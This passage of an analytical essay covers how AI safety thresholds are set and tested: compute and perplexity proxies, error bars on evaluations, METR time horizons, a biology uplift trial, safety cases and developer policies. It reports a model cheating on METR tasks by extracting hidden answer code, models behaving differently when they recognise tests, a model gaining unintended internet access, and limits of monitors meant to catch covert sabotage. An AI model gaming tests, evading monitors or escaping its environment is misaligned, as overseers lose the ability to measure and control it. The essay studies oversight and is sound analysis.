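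The published examples are also few, and they all come from one company. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity and mathematical ability might improve together because everything about AI models has been improving. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can become very good at predicting the mistakes that people commonly write.

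Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal steps in ability either. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which would make a limit there especially sensitive to measurement error.

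These problems prevent anyone from deriving a perplexity limit from a tolerable level of harm. The case for choosing one anyway is precautionary. If abilities arrive without warning and people are losing the means to monitor them, it makes sense to pause at some point before the next jump, though developers would have to choose that point by judgement.

### What makes a good stand-in

The comparison with older limits suggests three conditions, one of which is that the link between the measured quantity and harm should change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up. The air-to-blood ratio for lead drifted over decades, whereas three years of algorithmic progress can make a compute threshold wrong by a factor of 20. For perplexity, nobody has enough data to say how stable the link is.

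Measurement should also be cheap, repeatable, and precise enough for the decision. An error of 30% is acceptable for compute because the largest training runs are at least ten times larger than ordinary ones. For a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, a 30% error would be 0.23, which is the full difference between that model and GPT-3.5.

Finally, the reading should be hard to change without changing the risk. A smelter can't easily lower the reading on an official air monitor without emitting less lead. AI developers run the tests themselves, and they could alter a perplexity score more easily than they could hide tens of thousands of chips. Compute therefore meets this condition better than perplexity does, although a company can still shift its spending to forms of computation that the law doesn't count.

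How well a stand-in must meet these conditions depends on its use. A stand-in that triggers closer testing can be loosely linked to harm if it rarely misses a dangerous model, much as food laboratories use a cheap screening test before a more exact one. A stand-in used to set a ceiling on development needs a much closer link, because an error could either stop useful work or permit a catastrophe.

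A regulator could require closer testing when either compute or perplexity crosses a threshold. Suppose each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models (an invented figure). If the misses were independent, both triggers would miss only 4%. But neither measure captures abilities that come from reasoning while the model is in use. If that accounts for half of each trigger's misses, both would miss about 11%, because the models missed for this reason are the same for each trigger.

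## Testing a model against its threshold

A compute or perplexity score can flag a model for closer testing, but testers still have to find out what the model can do. They usually give it a set of tasks and compare the share it completes with the capability threshold. The tasks are only a sample of what people might ask of the model, so the comparison needs a decision rule, as a laboratory result does.

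Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% of the tasks in a hacking test, and a new model passes 42 out of 100 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The developer wants to be 95% confident that the true pass rate is below 50%. The upper bound on the pass rate is:

score + 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

For 42 out of 100, this gives an upper bound of 0.42 + 1.645 × 0.049, or about 50.1%, so the developer cannot declare the model below the threshold. If the model had passed 41 tasks, the bound would be 49.1% and the developer could declare it below. With a 42% pass rate on 400 tasks, the bound falls to about 46%.

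More tasks also reduce false alarms. If a model's true pass rate is 40%, a 100-task test under this rule clears it only 62% of the time, while a 400-task test clears it 99% of the time.

### Small tests and related questions

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Many specialised tests are too small for this approximation to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true pass rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

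The formula doesn't work when a model passes none or all of the tasks. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, as if the developer could be certain that the model will never succeed. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives an upper bound of about 12%. For 42 passes out of 100, it gives 50.2%, so the earlier conclusion stands.

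Related questions cause larger errors. If five tasks all involve the same piece of software, a model that understands the software may pass all five, and one that doesn't may fail them all. The test then contains less information than the number of tasks suggests:

effective number of tasks = tasks ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

If the 100 tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 33 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from 50% to 56%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard corrections for grouping also give unreliable intervals when the test is small.

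Running the same task several times creates a similar problem. The US non-profit METR normally runs each task six times. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of ten such tasks therefore provide far less information than 60 independent results would.

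*evalci* (2026), a paper about software for calculating these errors, cites work by Miller (2024) in which the correct standard error could be more than three times the one usually reported. If that were true of the invented hacking test, the bound for 400 tasks would be 54% instead of 46%, and the developer could no longer clear the model. The paper also reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant. A developer should therefore be careful about arguing that a new model is safe because it scored slightly lower than one already on the market.

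### Ability that the test does not draw out

Error bars cover only the random variation in which tasks are in the test and how the model happens to perform on them. A model may also score badly because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong software tools or too little time. Capability elicitation means getting the best performance the model can give, and any shortfall in it biases every score downward.

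In the invented case, suppose the testers underestimate the model's pass rate by 10 percentage points, so a model that could pass 52% of tasks passes only 42%. The upper bound is 50.1% with 100 tasks, 46% with 400 and 42.8% with 10,000. All three bounds are below the true 52%, and the largest test, though the most precise, gives the bound furthest from it. A laboratory can detect this kind of bias by testing a sample whose content is known, but nobody has a dangerous model of known ability to test in the same way.

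Testers can instead build an allowance for missed performance into the decision rule. If they think they might miss up to 10 points, they would compare the upper bound with 40% rather than 50%. On a test with 400 tasks, the model would then have to score 36% or less. To estimate the allowance, a developer could ask a second team to get the best score it can on the same tasks. If the first team got about 42% and the second got 49%, the first must have missed about 7 points, apart from random variation. That figure is a minimum, because a third team or a determined criminal might do better than the second.

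METR's staff first use a small practice set of tasks to choose the software that runs the model and to fix faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. They then measure the model on a separate, larger set, which stops them from tuning their methods to the tasks that count. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and adding more tasks doesn't correct for that.

### METR's time horizon

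A pass rate depends on which tasks the test includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, then fits a curve to the model's results. With t for the length of a task, h for the horizon and b for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form:

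chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and b = 1 would complete a four-hour task 33% of the time and a half-hour task 80% of the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

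| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of handling cheating attempts has a fault. Scoring them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Scoring them as successes gives the model credit for reading the answer. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

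If a regulator had set a hypothetical limit of 32 hours, the model would pass under METR's standard method with simple acceptance. It would fail if the regulator required the whole interval to be below the limit or used either of the other scoring methods. METR chose its standard method before the test, so it could not pick the method that gave the answer it preferred.

METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable as long as the trend continues and the scores are accurate. But OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

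METR gives no horizon above which it would be concerned, either in that post or on its page of current measurements. In an earlier evaluation, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be a low-risk improvement on previous models. Outsiders can see how METR judged each model but cannot work out how much further the horizon could rise before METR changed its judgement.

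### Errors in the scale itself

METR's interval doesn't cover every source of error. In January 2026, METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks and new testing software. The models had not changed, but the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours, even if METR had measured the model perfectly. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version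 of the analysis. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a limit stated in hours.

Equal multiples on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that counts the doublings left before a model reaches its limit could misjudge how close the model is.

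In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that the forecasts greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. For a safety limit, overstating a model's ability often errs on the side of caution. This is less reassuring for hacking, because breaking into a computer has a clear goal and the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

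### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, leaving few hard tasks to distinguish one strong model from another. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than 12 times the lower, compared with less than five times for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take people without measuring it.

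A saturated test can show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but not that it is still below a high one. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of that month's update, it had published no horizon for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5.

The remedy is to add harder tasks, but these are expensive. If three experts all attempt 50 new tasks that take 40 hours each, a developer has to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work before testing any model.

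*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published on November 20, 2026. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need human graders, who may disagree about what counts as a pass.

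### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Tests on a computer leave out the person using the model. If a threshold concerns how much a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a more direct test is to compare people who are given the model with people who aren't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial published. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not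 know which group each sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even if they did not finish.

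If a developer's threshold were a twofold uplift, the trial could not show that these models were below it, because the interval includes 2. It could support that claim for a threefold threshold, at least for novices doing tasks like these. The combined analysis warrants some caution because the researchers chose it only after seeing how few people had finished, but the interval for the planned comparison has the same upper end of 2.62.

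The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm would have required about 250 people in each group. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting rates of 12% and 27%. Expert estimates of uplift in other areas, such as those used to derive capability thresholds for cyberattacks, could be similarly inaccurate.

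The trial doesn't set an upper bound on how much newer models could help. Newer models may give better advice, people may have learned to use them more effectively, and developers have built tools around them for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, even for the models they tested. More skilled users might have got more help, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

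A higher score on a biology benchmark doesn't prove that uplift has risen by the same amount. The models in the trial already did well on such benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that wants to know how much a 2026 model helps novices has to run another trial. The earlier trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a new model may be on sale for months before results from a similar trial are available.

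### Applying safeguards without proof

When a test can't settle whether a model is over the threshold, a "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which adds safeguards unless it can show that the model doesn't need them. This is guarded acceptance applied to AI, because the developer presumes that the model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. That wording allows for a guard band but doesn't specify its width. Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but the model's test results were clearly better than its predecessor's. OpenAI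 followed the same logic that July when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

The main argument for the rule is that a false acceptance could be catastrophic and hard to reverse, whereas unnecessary safeguards can be removed later. Like the benchmark dose method, the rule also discourages small tests, because they produce wide intervals, which require the developer to add safeguards.

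Unnecessary safeguards burden legitimate users and the developer. Safeguards against biological misuse may block harmless questions from researchers, and the ASL-3 standard also requires stronger security to stop criminals from stealing the model. In the invented hacking test with 100 tasks, a model 10 points below the threshold would still get these safeguards 38% of the time. Once they are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether the model needs them.

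Developers can also weaken the rule by deciding for themselves what counts as ruling something out. Unless they state an error rate beforehand, one company may require 95% confidence and another may accept a single low score. The rule also works only if adequate safeguards exist, because without them the developer has to hold back the model or relax the rule. A later version of Anthropic's policy still lists thresholds that call for stronger measures, but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following those recommendations.

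Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for AI research at twice the historical pace of progress, and the rule would matter in applying it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November 2026, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison with the threshold is only approximate, because METR's earlier rate comes from 2024 and 2025, while the policy used 2018 to 2024.

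Simple acceptance would put Anthropic just below the threshold, because 1.9 is less than 2. A rule that required proof of crossing would also clear Anthropic, because the interval extends down to 1.5. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, Anthropic would have to act as though it had crossed. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's current policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

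Few outsiders can check either view. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

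### The time between tests

A test result also goes out of date. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5. The report for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. A developer that tests only before each release could therefore cross a threshold with an unreleased model without anyone checking.

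A developer can allow for growth by lowering the highest reading it will accept. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the formula is:

highest acceptable reading = limit ÷ 2^(time until next test ÷ doubling time)

According to METR, time horizons on the tasks it adopted in January 2026 have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or roughly every four months. At that rate, with tests every six months, the highest acceptable reading under the invented 32-hour limit is 32 ÷ 2^1.5, or about 11.3 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result under the standard method would leave no room below that figure, even before the developer adjusted for measurement error. Testing every two months would raise the highest acceptable reading to about 23 hours, but METR says that a single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

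The allowance for growth will be too small if ability doubles faster than assumed. If AI speeds up research and ability doubles every two months, for example, a developer that tests every six months would need a reading of 4 hours or less to stay within the same limit.

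## When no defensible number can be derived

Nobody may be able to defend a numerical limit for frontier AI, partly because its abilities grow at an unpredictable rate. Regulators in other fields have also had to decide what to allow when a hazard had no agreed tolerable level, or when the link model was little better than a guess. They usually do one of five things: require the best available technology, require several independent barriers, demand a reasoned argument that a system is safe, set a provisional limit, or forbid the activity until there is evidence.

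### Copying the cleanest plants

In 1970, the US Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Many of these pollutants cause cancer and have no known safe dose, so the wording seemed to require a limit of zero, which would have closed whole industries. EPA mostly avoided the decision, and in 20 years it set standards for only seven pollutants.

Congress changed the method in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants and told EPA to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve. In a large industry, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. In a hypothetical industry of 50 plants, if the cleanest six emit an average of 2 kg per tonne of product, the limit can be no higher than 2 kg per tonne, whatever the others emit.

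EPA can write a technology-based rule without a dose-response curve, and companies can't easily argue that the limit is impossible to meet. But a plant can comply and still endanger its neighbours. In 1994, EPA set a standard of this kind for plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide gas. Congress had required EPA to check the remaining risk within eight years of setting each standard, and that check did need a dose-response estimate. EPA checked the sterilisers in 2006, but in 2016 it concluded that the gas causes cancer at much lower doses than it had assumed. In 2022 it identified 23 plants whose neighbours could face a lifetime cancer risk of at least 1 in 10,000.

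For AI, a rule like this would help most with the weakest developers, whose safety frameworks fall far short of the best existing practices. But even the best practice may be too weak if the whole industry is inexperienced.

### Several barriers

Defence in depth means requiring several barriers, so that people remain safe if one fails. A typical reactor's fuel is sealed in metal tubes, inside a thick steel vessel, inside a containment building. Travers explains that NRC staff judge a plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance, rather than only comparing its risk with a number, when they decide whether it gives "adequate protection", the legal test for a licence. At the agency's 1999 workshop on its safety goals, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted the risk models and feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules.

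The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows how barriers can help when people misunderstand what is happening. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading indicator light, the operators thought the valve had closed, and they turned down the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

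The same accident shows that extra barriers can hide faults. Workers had apparently left two valves on the backup water supply closed after a test two days earlier. The plant ran normally without that supply, so nobody noticed until about eight minutes into the accident. Barriers can also share a weakness, as they did at Fukushima. A regulator without a risk estimate can't tell whether a fourth barrier is worth its cost, so the NRC tries to quantify each barrier where it can.

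### Safety cases and the Nimrod review

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The method suits systems that differ too much for one rule to cover them all, because each operator has to explain its own design.

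The best-known failure of a safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the safety case the year before. It rated fuel leaks in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although the RAF's inquiry found that the fleet had about 40 fuel leaks a year.

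Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for the people who operate the equipment to use. His findings suggest that the value of a safety case depends on how hard somebody tries to prove it wrong.

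### Provisional limits and bans

A provisional limit gives some protection while research continues, but it can stay in place for decades. In 1975, EPA adopted an interim limit of 50 micrograms per litre for arsenic in drinking water, a figure that dated from 1942. Congress told the agency to revise it by 1989, and EPA missed the deadline. In 1999, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the cancer risk from drinking water at the limit could be around 1 in 100. EPA chose a limit of 10 micrograms in 2001 and gave water systems until 2006 to comply, so the interim limit lasted 31 years. A review date protects people only if missing it has a consequence, such as an automatic tightening of the limit.

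Drug regulators forbid sales until the evidence exists. Since 1962, US manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is both safe and effective, normally by testing it on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. Putting the burden of proof on manufacturers gives them a reason to pay for good studies, but it also delays new drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell found in 1973 that they generally reached British patients before American ones.

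Even large trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one such death. Drug testing also relies on small trials being safe enough to run, which may not be true for an AI model that can escape during training.

### Whether rough estimates of AI risk help

Some researchers want to keep estimating AI risk numerically despite the poor data. SaferAI's Murray and colleagues argue that a quantitative model makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge each one. Ziosi and colleagues cite two other 2025 proposals, by Campos and colleagues and Wisakanto and colleagues, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto's team asks assessors for bands of likelihood and severity, and for the evidence and assumptions behind them.

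SaferAI's cyber study contains a small example of the benefit. Readers can spot the mistake of the expert who apparently overlooked the baseline because the expert gave a number, and they would have missed it if the expert had only said "fairly unlikely".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis and that governments should prefer policies that limit the damage whichever forecast is right. Developers have doubts too. OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

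In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason not to quote one probability for AI as a whole, but it doesn't rule out estimates for a particular model with particular safeguards. The risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor also depends on how people build and run the reactor, and engineers calculate that risk partly to find out what to change.

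Both sides' arguments depend on how far AI meets the conditions that made numerical limits workable elsewhere. The first condition is past data. Fraud and ransomware have years of records, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe, though there have been lesser failures. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

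The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learns from incidents at reactors by estimating how likely each was to lead to core damage. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI developer had 50 incidents in a year. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk for the year would be about 1 in 2,000. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk would be about 5%. The developer can count the incidents, but nobody has a tested model for calculating the chance that an AI incident becomes a catastrophe.

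The causal link between a measurement and harm also has to stay stable long enough to use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A test that once predicted how models behave in real use can therefore stop doing so.

OpenAI also reports that its tests were biased in an unexpected direction. Models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A developer can use such a test to help choose between two models, but not to determine how often either will misbehave.

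Independent measurement has improved slightly. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal models, data and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. A smelter's owner has no comparable say over what an official air monitor reports. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

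Rough numbers are most useful for learning from failures. Suppose a developer predicted that its agents would break out of their test environment once in ten years, and they did so twice in one year. If the prediction were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 200, so the developer would have to admit that its estimate was wrong. If it had called a breakout "unlikely", it could keep using the same word. For catastrophes, such correction comes too late, so the sceptics are right that nobody should release a model just because its estimated risk is below a set figure. But describing the risk in words doesn't solve this problem, because the description relies on the same weak evidence and is harder to prove wrong.

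### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, came close to forbidding an activity until safeguards existed. It defined capability levels and the protections each required, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

The company replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its models had approached some thresholds, and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company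 to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The third reason is the most convincing. A company can keep its promise despite ambiguous results by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, and Anthropic says it did this. But it complained that ambiguous results gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Anthropic could also have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's intent.

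The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade itself against them. Every three to six months, it issues a risk report that explains how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

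These reports are close to safety cases. They must assess the overall level of risk, but the numbers in Anthropic's announcement set the schedule for the reports, not a maximum risk. A fixed schedule has some value because outsiders can easily see when a report is late. However, Anthropic could publish every report on time while the reported risk keeps rising.

### OpenAI's guidelines and staged reviews

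*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning in its September 2026 guidelines. It wants developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

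OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. In their performance reviews, the managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case and any incidents. This could discourage the kind of carelessness that Haddon-Cave found, though it gives managers a reason to play incidents down. OpenAI also recommends storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that agents can't hide what they did and investigators have reliable evidence.

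The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a time limit. Staff can enforce these limits because they can observe the quantities directly, but staying within the limits doesn't show that the risk of a catastrophe is below any particular level.

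OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The company organises its protections in four layers. During training, it relies mostly on isolated computer environments and monitoring. Once models have wider access, it relies more on their training to behave as intended and on controls in the surrounding system.

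This resembles a drug trial, which exposes more people only as evidence accumulates. But the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, while OpenAI makes its own decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since disclosed that a central control can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, as IT之家 reported in November. That figure is useful because outsiders could check it with a drill, but it doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem, which may be much longer.

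The work of the outside assessors shows what an AI safety case might contain. Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did

The third claim depends heavily on the last. If a model had made three attempts and monitors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, they would miss all three 12.5% of the time. Detecting no attempts is therefore weak evidence until somebody has measured how well the monitors work.

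### Limiting the pace

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026, proposes legislation that would limit how fast companies develop AI and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

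A waiting period can be set without estimating harm or capability. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, however quickly AI can do the work. An inspector would mainly need to know when the model was finished and what staff then used it for. Staff use could be hard to check in a company whose employees use AI for most of their programming.

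The limit applies to the number of steps, not their size, so an AI company that may take only four steps a year has a reason to make each one larger. Crews in the halibut fishery off Alaska responded similarly when their fishing time was limited. As more boats joined the fishery, managers shortened the season to stay within the catch limit, and by the early 1990s crews were racing to catch as much as possible in a few 24-hour openings. An AI company can also keep using its previous model while it waits to take the next step.

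Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A single METR evaluation can take that long, which would leave little time to act on a bad result. Even 90 days would be too short for a trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory, whose results took months to appear. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

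Amodei's last principle would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This ties the pace of development to evidence of safety, but it still requires choosing a capability threshold. OpenAI's proposal for common limits, based partly on perplexity, has the same problem, and InfoCom notes that it does not specify how the limits would be enforced. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

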